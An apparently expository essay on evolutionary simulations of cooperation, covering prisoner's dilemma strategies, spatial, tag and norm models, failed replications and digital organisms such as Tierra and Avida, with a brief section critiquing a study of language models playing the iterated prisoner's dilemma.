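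Each player copies the other's last move, so a mistaken defection passes back and forth indefinitely. From round 3 on, they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Another mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. In a very long match with rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of the time both cooperating, half alternating and a quarter both defecting. They then average 2.25 points, which is 25% less than they would get from constant cooperation and the same as two players choosing at random.

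When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of flipping, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. The new winner cooperated less than the average entry, and tit-for-tat cooperated more than the average. The test is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have made their programs more forgiving if they had known that moves could flip.

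### Axelrod's evolving strategies

Axelrod also simulated a population of the programs from the second tournament. Programs that scored well became more common in the next generation, and after 1,000 generations tit-for-tat, which had won the tournament, was the most common. No new strategy could appear in this simulation, so it showed only which of the submitted programs would spread.

Axelrod's 1987 simulation let strategies evolve. An agent chose each move based on the last three rounds, which can go 64 different ways, and needed six more instructions for the start of a match. A string of 70 Cs (cooperate) and Ds (defect) therefore described a complete strategy, giving 2⁷⁰ possible strategies. Populations of 20 agents evolved by mutation and selection for 50 to 150 generations. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that Axelrod's evolutionary runs almost always ended in cooperation,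 with tit-for-tat prevailing.

Those runs were probably too short to judge whether cooperation lasts. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that even in these runs, cooperation collapsed into defection and then recovered. Later researchers ran similar simulations for up to 90,000 generations and found the same cycles.

### From defection to generosity and back

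Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied these cycles with agents that make mistakes. Their 1992 simulation began with 100 random strategies, each with one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. In their first runs, the more generous strategies always won. Then Nowak found that his random number generator was biased and produced some strategies, including tit-for-tat, too often. With a correct generator, the population always ended up defecting.

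The first result was a modelling artefact, but it contained a clue. After two weeks of failures, Nowak and Sigmund found that they could restore cooperation by making tit-for-tat just 1% of the starting population. Discover describes what happened next:

1. Defectors took over by exploiting agents that cooperated too readily. For about 100 generations, tit-for-tat barely survived.
2. With few victims left, defectors mostly met each other and earned 1 point a round. The remaining tit-for-tat players earned more from one another, so they spread.
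3. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced tit-for-tat, because it recovers from mistakes. By about generation 300 it was firmly established.

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it cooperates one time in three after its partner defects. With Axelrod's scoring, a higher chance of forgiving would reward defection. An agent that defects once and then cooperates again gets 5 points, then an average of 3*g* in the next round, where *g* is its partner's chance of forgiving. Cooperating in both rounds would have given it 6, so defecting scores more if *g* is above 1/3.

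The 1992 simulation stopped changing at this point, but Sigmund doubted that such a state would last once new strategies could appear. Among generous players, an agent that always cooperates does at least as well as anyone else, since nobody defects on purpose, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. A defector earns 5 points a round from each unconditional cooperator and about 2.3 from each generous player, while both of those types earn about 3. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than a quarter of the population, defectors outscore everyone and the cycle begins again. In a population of strict tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators would have to reach about half, so although generosity solves the problem of mistakes, it also means that less drift toward unconditional cooperation is enough for defectors to invade.

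Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, let mutation introduce new strategies and found a different winner. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by accident, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, so the mistake disrupts only two rounds.

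Win-stay lose-shift also resists the drift toward unconditional cooperation. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting until another accident stops it. Unconditional cooperators therefore do worse than the residents and can't become common. The population stays cooperative by exploiting its most helpful members, which is awkward for anyone hoping to produce altruism this way.

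Win-stay lose-shift does not fully protect against defectors. It returns to cooperation every other round with a permanent defector, who therefore alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point. That averages 3 points, exactly what cooperators earn from one another, so defectors could invade if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were slightly larger.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a class of strategies that fix the relationship between two players' scores, whatever the other player does. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give an equation that can be rearranged as

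*O* − *κ* = *χ*(*S* − *κ*),

where *S* is the average payoff of the player using the strategy and *O* is the opponent's. The player chooses *κ* and *χ*, within limits. An extortionate strategy sets *κ* to the payoff for mutual defection, which is 0 when helping costs *c* and gives the partner *b*. The opponent then gets only a fraction *χ* of what the extortioner gets.

With *b* = 5, *c* = 1 and *χ* = 1/2, one such strategy cooperates with probability 7/11 after its opponent cooperates and never cooperates after a defection. If the opponent cooperates in a fraction *x* of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 7*x*/11 of them. Their payoffs are:

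- Opponent: 5 × 7*x*/11 − *x* = 24*x*/11
- Extortioner: 5*x* − 7*x*/11 = 48*x*/11

The extortioner earns twice as much as its opponent for any value of *x*. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 2.2 points a round and the extortioner about 4.4.

Extortion works well against an opponent that adjusts its play to raise its own score, but badly in a population where extortion is common, because two extortioners end up defecting against each other and earn nothing. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion can help cooperation get started in reasonably large populations, as tit-for-tat does, but is not a stable outcome of selection there. Extortioners persist only in very small populations, where doing better than one's partner matters more.

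Stewart and Plotkin made the opposite choice, setting *κ* to the payoff for mutual cooperation, *b* − *c*, which is 4 with the same numbers. A generous player with *χ* = 1/2 then falls short of 4 by twice as much as its opponent does. One such strategy always cooperates after its opponent cooperates, and cooperates with probability 4/11 after its opponent defects. Against it, a permanent defector earns about 1.8 points a round, while the generous player loses about 0.4. The defector scores more than the generous player in their match, but in a population of generous players it earns about 1.8 a round while the others earn about 4.

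There is a limit to how generous a strategy can be. Stewart and Plotkin showed that, under weak selection, a generous strategy of this type resists selection for any other strategy if *χ* is at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) but less than 1, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 100 the minimum is 0.508, so the example above is slightly too forgiving. In a population of 10 the minimum is 0.579, so the strategy must punish more strictly.

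They also ran 1,000 simulated populations of 100 agents, all starting with extortionate strategies, and the average strategy moved steadily towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the resistant generous strategies than expected by chance. These strategies are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so populations could still spend much of their time elsewhere. Unconditional cooperators can also drift in, even when the generous strategies resist replacement by selection.

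All these simulations keep the payoffs fixed. In a 2014 follow-up, *Collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin let agents also evolve how much they put into helping. Putting in more raised both the benefit and the cost. Cooperation often collapsed even though agents could help more, and average payoffs could fall even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation rose.

### Why populations keep leaving every equilibrium

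Remembering only one round severely restricts a strategy, and a smarter one might conceivably end the cycles. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen tested this with agents whose strategies had no limit on their complexity. Each agent is a finite state automaton, a simple machine whose current state determines its move and whose partner's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat needs two states. Mutations can add or delete a state, change the move in a state, or change which state follows another, so any automaton can eventually evolve into any other.

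The simulations typically began with everyone defecting, and agents played four rounds on average. Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria, where no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. Some of these equilibria were cooperative and others were not, but the population eventually left each one.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that a population can always leave an equilibrium if matches are long enough. A mutant that does as well as the existing strategy spreads by chance, as when tit-for-tat drifts to unconditional helping, and this allows a second mutant to invade. Other two-step invasions lead from defection back to cooperation. Such invasions accounted for more than 80% of departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. García and van Veelen's later paper concludes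 that making the agents smarter would not stop the cycles between cooperation and defection.

The cycles don't determine how much cooperation there is on average. In a 2010 working paper, van Veelen and Garcia expected populations to be "(somewhat) reciprocal and (reasonably) cooperative". But *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), which they wrote with David Rand and Nowak, found that defection was substantially more common than cooperation when agents met at random. A small amount of assortment was enough to produce high levels of cooperation.

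### Mutation can slow the drift

More recent simulations show that cooperation can last much longer without assortment. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) found high levels of cooperation at intermediate mutation rates, even when the benefit of helping was barely larger than the cost. Earlier work had suggested that the benefit needed to be at least twice the cost for such cooperation among agents that remember one round.

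Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, extended this to larger populations. With 1,000 agents and strong selection, the share of time spent cooperating depended heavily on the chance that an agent switched to a random strategy in each generation:

| Mutation rate | Where the population spent its time |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | More in defection than in cooperation |
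| 0.5% to 5% | Nearly all in cooperation |
| Above 5% | Nearly all in between |

Cooperation usually ended when reciprocators drifted into being too lenient. In large populations, mutation slowed this drift by maintaining a mixture of strategies. It also supplied new tit-for-tat players, which helped defecting populations return to cooperation. In populations of 100, more mutation made cooperative periods shorter. With 1,000 or more agents, cooperation survived even when a helper lost 99.7% as much as the recipient gained.

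These results fit García and van Veelen's better than they first appear to. García and van Veelen used a mutation rate of 0.01%, close to the range where Nowak's populations mostly defected, and they argued that how new strategies arise matters more than how sophisticated they are. But Nowak's success also depended on a mutation rule that favoured strategies that almost always or almost never cooperate in a given situation. When mutants were spread evenly over the possible strategies, the populations did much worse. His agents also remembered only one or two rounds. It would be risky to assume that the same mutation rates would protect cooperation among more complex agents.

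A designer who removes every exploiter from a simulated society could make its cooperation more fragile, because nothing would then select against excessive leniency. These results also don't show that cooperation survives in larger groups, because the agents in Nowak's large populations still played in pairs.

### Language models against 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies. They gave each model the payoffs and the history of the match, then asked it to choose between cooperating and defecting. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models did about as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliated against defection and could return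 to cooperating afterwards.

This is evidence that the models can play reciprocal strategies, but they did not learn to do so in the tournament. Axelrod's results and decades of commentary on them are widely available in text, so the models may have been applying familiar advice. (Training models through repeated play is a different experiment.)

Singh and colleagues also changed an opponent's strategy in the middle of a match to see how quickly players adapted. In their table, the best model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4, yet they write in the introduction that the models adapted more slowly than people. They say that people cooperated more than the models after the change, but the table shows cooperation rates of 62% for people and 67% for the model. Some of the payoffs also look wrong. Under the tournament's scoring, a model that cooperated in 81% of rounds could average at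 most about 3.4 points, but the table lists 4.25. The experiment had only ten human participants, so it would be weak evidence even without these contradictions. It does not settle whether language models or people adapt faster.

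## Simulations of networks, markers and norms, and what happened when they were re-run

Nowak and Sigmund found the fault in their own random number generator, but other modelling artefacts were discovered only after someone else rewrote the program that produced them, often years later. In the best-studied cases, agents don't remember past partners, and whether they help depends on where they live, what marker a partner carries, or who might punish them for refusing.

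### Cooperation on a grid

In 1992, Nowak and Robert May filled a square grid with cooperators and defectors. Each agent played a one-round prisoner's dilemma with each of its eight neighbours and with itself. A cooperator got 1 point from every cooperator it played. A defector got more from each cooperator, for example 1.9 points, and nobody got anything from a defector. All agents then updated at the same moment, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, in constantly shifting patterns.

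This happens because cooperators gain ground along straight borders but lose it at corners. Along a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and gets 6 points, including one from playing against itself. The defector opposite touches three cooperators and gets 5.7, so it switches to cooperation. But a defector at the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and gets 9.5. No cooperator can get more than 9, so all the cooperators around that corner switch to defection. EvoLudo, an online collection of simulations, shows the kaleidoscopic patterns that develop from symmetrical starting positions.

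Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected to having all agents act at the same instant, since nothing in the real world makes everyone do so. When they let agents update one at a time, cooperation disappeared, probably because this breaks up the straight borders that cooperators need.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied in 1994 that cooperators can also survive when agents update one at a time, if defectors gain somewhat less. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, tested the cases in between, where only some of the agents update at each step. They found an abrupt switch between universal defection and a mixture of strategies, so a small change in timing can decide the outcome.

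Simultaneous updating is sometimes appropriate. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* uses it to represent populations whose generations don't overlap (annual plants would be an example), and one-at-a-time updating for those whose generations do overlap.

Letting agents play against themselves also matters. Without the extra point from self-play, a cooperator on a straight border scores 5 and loses to a defector, which scores 5.7. The textbook chapter *Robustness and fragility* provides switches for self-play, timing and random errors, so readers can test each assumption separately.

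Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 that living among neighbours can even make cooperation rarer. They used the snowdrift game, in which two drivers face a blocked road. Suppose a clear road is worth 5 points to each driver and clearing it takes 4 points of work. If both dig, they split the work and each gets 3 points. If only one digs, that driver gets 1 point and the other gets 5. If neither digs, both get 0.

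Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. With random pairing, the population settles at one-third diggers, where digging and not digging pay equally well. On a grid, diggers often ended up rarer than under random pairing, and they disappeared if digging was expensive enough. A strategy that does best among its opposites gains little from forming clusters. (Even a lone digger comes out ahead, so digging here is cooperation but not altruism.)

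The 1992 finding that clusters can protect cooperators still holds, but whether they do depends on the game, the payoffs and the timing, much as the network rule depends on the order of births and deaths.

### The demographic prisoner's dilemma

Joshua Epstein's 1998 demographic prisoner's dilemma avoids Huberman and Glance's objection because its agents act one at a time, in an order that the program keeps reshuffling. The simulation starts with 100 agents on a grid of 900 cells. Each is a cooperator or a defector for life and starts with 6 units of resources. On its turn, an agent moves at random, plays the prisoner's dilemma with any neighbours, and has a child in an adjacent cell if it has enough resources. It dies if its resources fall below zero.

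Two cooperators gain 5 units each when they meet, and two defectors lose 5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 6 and the cooperator loses 6. In the basic version, cooperators soon occupied nearly 780 cells.

Defectors can't survive without cooperators in this simulation, because two meetings with other defectors are enough to kill a newborn one. When Epstein cut the gain from mutual cooperation from 5 units to 1, the numbers of cooperators and defectors rose and fell like those of predators and prey. In some runs the cooperators died out, and the defectors soon followed.

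Epstein also reported that cooperation persisted when half of all children had a different strategy from their parent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because at that rate half of all newborns are cooperators whatever their parents' strategies. New cooperators therefore keep appearing even if selection works against them.

Radax and Rengs (2009), in *Replication of the Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to reproduce Epstein's numbers without access to his code. They listed seven details that were unclear or seemed unlikely to matter. For example, an agent that runs out of resources on another agent's turn might die immediately or die only when its own turn comes. Each detail had two options, which gave 128 versions of the program.

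Only one version matched Epstein's figures for the basic setting, and it updated all agents at the same time, which Epstein had explicitly ruled out. The researchers later repeated the exercise with 200 runs per version instead of 30. This time, none of the 122 versions they could test matched his figures for the basic setting, though six matched those for a second setting, in which agents die of old age.

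The new program reproduced the broad result much better than it did the numbers. Cooperators still flourished without memory or markers, and the swings appeared when cooperation brought smaller benefits.

### Donating to similar agents

In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) gave agents a marker instead of a location and had them meet at random. Each of the 100 agents has a tolerance and a tag between 0 and 1. An agent donates to a partner if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. The donor loses 0.1 points and the partner gains 1 point.

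Each agent gets three opportunities to donate per generation. The program then compares every agent with another chosen at random and copies the higher scorer. One copy in ten receives a new random tag, and one in ten has its tolerance raised or lowered slightly.

Agents donated at 73.6% of opportunities, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. The rate fell to 4.3% when agents had two opportunities per generation instead of three. Raising the cost to 0.3 made almost no difference, but raising it to 0.6 reduced the rate to 2.2%.

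Most of the population usually belonged to one cluster of agents with nearly identical tags. While everyone in a cluster is alike, selection hardly acts against tolerance, so tolerance drifts upwards. Suppose the typical member has a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02. A mutant with a tag of 0.51 and a tolerance of 0.005 then receives donations from the others and gives them nothing. Its descendants take over and donate to one another, and the process starts again. Riolo and colleagues compared this to the cycles among conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators and defectors in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

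In 2002, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt pointed out that tolerance could never fall below zero, so two agents with the same tag had to donate to each other. Since up to 97% of a dominant cluster had exactly the same tag, most agents could not refuse most of their partners. When Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall very slightly below zero, so that an agent could refuse everyone, the donation rate dropped to 1.5%.

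Riolo and his co-authors replied that this version created non-donors too readily. Their objection was reasonable, because when an agent with zero tolerance mutates, half the changes are downward, so about one in 20 of its copies would refuse everyone. They reported that cooperation did emerge under less biased mutation, including in a version with a separate switch for never donating, though its extent depended on many factors. In a later re-implementation with such a switch, however, agents donated at only 1.6% of opportunities when mutation could turn donating off and on again, and never when it could only turn donating off.

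Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rewrote the whole model and found further problems. The table gives results for the original settings of three opportunities and a cost of 0.1.

| Program | Who ran it | Donation rate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Riolo and colleagues | 73.6% |
| Tolerance can fall just below zero | Roberts and Sherratt | 1.5% |
| Tags must differ by less than the tolerance, not by the same amount or less | Edmonds and Hales | 0.0% |
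| Tolerance fixed at zero, ties broken at random | Edmonds and Hales | 75.3% |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, ties broken as in the original | Edmonds and Hales | 0.0% |
| Small random changes to tags during copying, ties broken at random | Edmonds and Hales | 4.0% |

Changing "no more than" to "less than" alters a single character in the code. It lets an agent with zero tolerance refuse an identical partner. With this change, donation vanished at every number of opportunities and every cost that Edmonds and Hales tried.

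The rows with tolerance fixed at zero undermine the original interpretation just as much. With random tie-breaking, agents donated slightly more often when they helped only agents whose tags exactly matched their own, so tolerance of similar agents was not what kept donation going. Edmonds and Hales also counted donations between agents with different tags and found almost none.

The published description doesn't specify what happens when two agents' scores tie. In the original program, a tied agent seems to have kept its place. If nobody shares a tag and nobody is tolerant, all scores are zero and every comparison is a tie. Random tie-breaking then copies some agents anyway, which creates groups of agents with identical tags, who have to donate to each other. Under the original rule, such groups would hardly ever form. With two opportunities per generation, the choice of tie rule changed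 the result from 4.4% to 42.6%.

Edmonds and Hales concluded that the model supports the much narrower claim that compulsory donation between agents with identical tags can sustain cooperation if groups of identical agents can copy themselves exactly. This is close to kin selection, because the assortment comes from common descent. It is little evidence of how agents behave when they are free to refuse.

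In 2006, Lee Spector and Jon Klein recovered much of the lost cooperation by putting the agents on a ring and letting each one interact only with the agent on either side. Agents that could refuse identical partners donated in 56% of opportunities, and in about 84% with a lower mutation rate. But adding a reversible switch for never donating reduced the rate to about 16%.

### Helping that stops at the group's edge

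Hammond and Axelrod (2006), in *Evolution of contingent altruism when cooperation is expensive*, combined markers with locations and removed the built-in bias towards similar agents. Each agent has one of four colours. Two other inherited traits determine whether it helps agents of its own colour and whether it helps agents of other colours, so it can help everyone, nobody, only its own colour or only the other colours. Colour and strategy mutate separately, so a free-rider can have the same colour as the helpers around it.

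The agents live on a grid of 2,500 cells, each with four neighbours. An agent starts every period with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbour lowers this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. Children go into empty cells next to their parent, and each agent has a 10% chance of dying per period.

Hammond and Axelrod switched locations and colours on and off separately, which shows how much each contributes. In the table, "helpers" are agents that help everyone or only their own colour.

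| Version | Helpers | Choices to help | Helpers when help costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random meetings, no colours | 4.6% | 4.6% | not given |
| Neighbours, no colours | 74.4% | 75.3% | 13.7% |
| Random meetings, colours | 22.0% | 14.5% | not given |
| Neighbours and colours | 89.0% | 74.2% | 68.0% |

Colours alone did little to promote helping, which supports Roberts and Sherratt's criticism of the earlier model. Once agents can refuse to help others of their own colour, free-riders with the right colour make it an unreliable marker. Colours made the most difference when agents also had neighbours and helpers had to give up a lot.

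When helping required only a small sacrifice, agents chose to help about three-quarters of the time, with or without colours. But with colours, 76% of agents helped only their own colour, and 13% helped everyone.

The reason is competition for space at the borders between patches of different colours. Children settle next to their parents, so neighbours of the same colour are often relatives. An agent that exchanges help with two neighbours of its own colour has a 16% chance of reproducing. An agent of another colour that lives among free-riders stays at 12%, so its patch tends to lose the competition for the empty cells between them. Free-riders can do well inside a patch of helpers, but once they fill a region they lose ground to helpers of another colour. An agent that helps across the border makes its competitors for space more likely to reproduce.

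This is the in-group limit, and nobody programmed the agents to prefer it. It also appeared with two colours instead of four, when agents misjudged colour 10% of the time, and when the population began with only free-riders. Critics of ozb's plan worried that agents might learn to treat one another well but not humans. Here, selection produced a limit of that kind even among agents that differed only in colour.

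Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, describe their attempt to rewrite a closely related model by the same researchers that also combined neighbours and colours. Wilensky wrote the first version during a talk by Axelrod. Its results seemed to match the original's, but a closer comparison showed that 69% of agents helped only their own colour, compared with 76% in the original.

Wilensky and Rand first suspected that the mismatch came from how agents exchanged help. Neighbours acted at the same time in one program and took turns in the other. Changing this gave the same results as before, and they then proved that the difference could not matter. Part of the mismatch arose because a student had misread variable names and counted unconditional helpers instead of acts of help. Correcting that error made the two models look even less alike.

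Two differences in timing remained. In the new program, agents reproduced before they had exchanged any help that period, which made the population smaller and the results more variable. The program also processed agents in a fixed order, so some always had the first chance at an empty cell. Fixing both brought the share of agents that helped only their own colour to 75%. The overall rate of helping still differed slightly, at 77% compared with 74%.

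In all the published versions, a large majority of agents helped only their own colour, so the main result survived. It is probably the most secure finding in this group of simulations, and it counts against the hope that simulated worlds will produce help for outsiders.

### Punishing those who do not punish

In Axelrod's 1986 model of norms, which has no neighbours or markers, twenty agents get repeated opportunities to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Each opportunity has a known chance that any given agent will see the defection, and an agent defects if its boldness is higher than that chance. An agent's vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. The punisher then loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. Both traits have eight levels from 0 to 1 and evolve by selection and mutation.

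Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations ended differently, but he correctly concluded that the norm against defection would usually collapse, since agents do better by leaving punishment to others. He then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and does not punish it. With the metanorm, the norm held in all five runs, and he concluded that the metanorm could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

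Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran the metanorm version of Axelrod's model 1,000 times for a million generations each, which took more computing than Axelrod had available in 1986. After 100 generations the norm was in place in nearly every run, as Axelrod had found. By the end, the norm had collapsed in about 70% of the runs.

The norm fails because it deters defection too well. When all 19 rivals punish every defection they see, an agent that defects gains 3 points and each rival loses 1, so it gains 4 points relative to each rival. If all 19 see it, their punishment takes 171 points from it and 2 from each of them, so it loses 169 points relative to each rival. Defecting therefore improves its relative score only when the chance of being seen is below 4/169, or about 2%.

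The few defections that remain profitable are almost never seen, and neither are failures to punish them. Agents that would never punish therefore do as well as the rest, so vengefulness can fall by chance. Eventually a bold mutant appears when hardly anyone is willing to punish it. Conditional cooperators likewise drift into unconditional helping because it does no worse.

Surprisingly, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm held in almost all runs. This happened because defectors then appeared often enough for selection to keep acting against agents that failed to punish.

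Other changes made the norm collapse. This happened quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided the metanorm's costs and penalties by ten, which they considered more realistic. People may criticize a colleague for being late to a meeting, but they rarely criticize others for letting it pass. The norm was also almost certain to collapse in the long run under a different selection rule, in which the program repeatedly picks two agents and copies the higher scorer.

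The model also uses a single trait for punishing both defectors and those who don't punish them. Galan and Izquierdo thought the norm was unlikely to last without this link, because agents could then obey the norm and leave enforcement to others. So even the runs in which the norm survives depend on an assumption Axelrod built in.

In the long run, the share of time the simulation spends in each state is the same wherever it starts. *Axelrod's metanorms models* treats the simulation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The result depends on mutation, which can turn any population into any other in a single generation, though most such jumps are extremely unlikely.

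The re-run also had a questionable rule for copying agents. Axelrod's program copies an agent twice if its score is at least one standard deviation above the average. When nobody defects, all scores are equal and the standard deviation is zero, so every agent qualifies. In that case, Galan and Izquierdo's program copied all 20 agents twice and discarded half of the copies at random, which can change the mix of agents considerably. They warned in a note that this choice could affect the long-run results.

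In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues give an example in which average vengefulness fell from 0.71 to 0.55 in one generation for this reason alone. When they copied each agent once in this special case, only 13% of 1,000 runs ended in collapse. A literal reading of Axelrod's rule favours copying everyone twice, the version in which 70% of runs collapsed, but that makes little sense as a model of success. A million generations may also be too few to show where the slower version settles.

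The metanorm can therefore hold back defection for a long time among 20 agents facing enormous penalties. Neither re-run supports the claim that it does so permanently. Larger groups were not tested in either re-run, but Galan and Izquierdo's mathematics suggests that punishing would be even less worthwhile in them.

### Checks for a simulated society

Rewriting a program from its description is a demanding check, but if the results differ, a single rewrite may not show which version is wrong. Edmonds and Hales wrote two versions of the tag model. These matched each other but not the published table, so a simple programming error in their code was an unlikely explanation. The norms model shows that a re-run can also introduce an artefact, so re-runs need the same scrutiny as the original.

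The original researchers also have to publish enough data. Epstein reported the average and spread of 30 runs per setting, but a reliable statistical comparison would have needed at least 164. With 30 original runs, a comparison would miss a real difference about half the time, no matter how many new runs were added.

Testing only two values of a setting can be misleading. Galan and Izquierdo found that the norm collapsed sooner when they cut the mutation rate from 1% to 0.1%. Mahmoud and colleagues tried a range of rates and found that collapse was most common at around 0.5%, where it happened in 80% of runs, and did not happen at all at 0.01%. They used only ten runs for most rates, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, but collapse clearly doesn't become steadily more common as the mutation rate falls.

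The timing of updates is worth testing separately because it is easy to vary and often affects the results. In the demographic model, switching between simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating significantly changed the results in all 64 comparisons for each of the two settings. Changing the random number generator made a difference in no more than five.

Mathematics can show which long-run outcomes are possible and suggest simulations that nobody would otherwise try. Galan and Izquierdo's equations predicted that a greater temptation to defect would strengthen the norm, and their simulations confirmed it. But the equations treat boldness as continuous, while the program allows only eight levels. An agent in the program can't have a boldness of 4/169, so the equations only approximate the program's behaviour.

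These checks would have exposed the tag model's main weakness only if somebody had also asked what its agents could not do. A designer who wants to produce altruism in a simulated world should make sure that agents can refuse any partner, including one exactly like themselves, and that such refusals keep arising. If the program makes the most common pairs help each other, a high rate of helping is not evidence that selection favours helping.

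## Digital organisms and evolved robots

The tag model contained no strategy for refusing an identical partner. Researchers can reduce such restrictions by evolving the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory or processor time. Evolved robots have controllers, usually small neural networks, whose connection strengths mutate between generations. The experimenter decides what the agents consist of and what they compete for, but does not list their strategies in advance. In most experiments on altruism, though, the experimenter still supplies the helpful act, as an instruction or a network output, and selection determines when agents use it.

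### Parasites, cooperators and cheaters in Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray argued that simulations with predefined genes and fitness rules were a dead end. His alternative, Tierra, is a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one organism, an 80-instruction program that finds its own beginning and end, reserves space for an offspring and copies itself there. Its descendants fill the memory until there are about 375 of them. The system then starts deleting organisms, mainly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Organisms cannot overwrite one another, but they can run one another's instructions.

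The first parasite arose when a single altered bit turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the organism's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring reproduced by running the routine of any ordinary organism close enough in memory. They did their hosts no direct harm, but they were shorter and competed well for space. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could not find a routine to run, and the two populations rose and fell like predators and prey.

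Later organisms, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. One hyper-parasite differs from Ray's original organism in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, and from then on the parasite spends its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives.

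A cooperative form with 61 instructions then took over. To find its own beginning, it jumps to a marker at the end of the organism just before it in memory, and execution continues from there into its own first instruction. It can therefore reproduce only next to an organism like itself. Finally, a 27-instruction cheater evolved. It sits between two cooperators, intercepts the processor as execution passes from one to the other, and loads its own location and size, so the cooperator's processor copies the cheater.

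Exploiters thus arose at several stages, though Ray had designed the first organism only to copy itself. The cooperation is a weaker example of altruism, because a cooperator that catches its neighbour's jump seems to lose nothing. The neighbour's processor does the work and only passes through an idle marker. Ray attributed the cooperation to the population's high relatedness, but he did not vary relatedness to test this. He also thought selection favoured the cooperators because sharing markers let them be 24% smaller than the original organism, which may explain most of the cooperation.

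In Ray's community of self-copying digital organisms, parasites preserved variety that competition would otherwise have removed. He started with 20 sizes of organism and switched mutation off, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. Exploiters were also useful in Nowak's simulations, where mutants kept reciprocators from becoming too lenient.

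### Self-sacrifice in Avida

Avida is a later system in which self-copying programs live on a grid and compete for its cells. Researchers can add an instruction to the language and count how often organisms evolve to use it. In 2004, Sherri Goings, Jeff Clune, Charles Ofria and Robert Pennock used Avida to study suicide, modeling it on a strain of *E. coli* whose cells sometimes burst and release a toxin that kills unrelated bacteria but spares relatives. Johnson, Strauss and colleagues (2014) report in *More Bang For Your Buck* that suicidal altruism evolved in that study even though the organisms could not communicate. It was most likely to evolve where relatives lived close together, and less likely where the program scattered them at random.

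Johnson and colleagues then let organisms evolve to check their surroundings before exploding. Their grid had 3,600 cells, and each run lasted about 3,000 generations. An organism that ran the explosion instruction had a 5% chance of exploding, which killed it and everything in the surrounding 5 × 5 block whose genome differed from its own by more than three instructions. A second instruction tested whether the proportion of relatives nearby was below a threshold set by the organism.

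The first organism could only reproduce. By the end, the typical organism ran the explosion instruction twice and the checking instruction once, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that had no effect. Organisms that could check killed more competitors per explosion, and they beat organisms that exploded without checking.

This is an extreme form of altruism, and it is strictly limited to the in-group, because the act that helps relatives kills everyone else. But self-sacrifice can evolve without such killing. *Suicidal selection*, another Avida study, found that kin selection alone is enough, and that self-sacrifice is more beneficial when the dying organism passes resources to relatives than when it injures outsiders. However, direct gifts worked only within a narrower range of definitions of kin.

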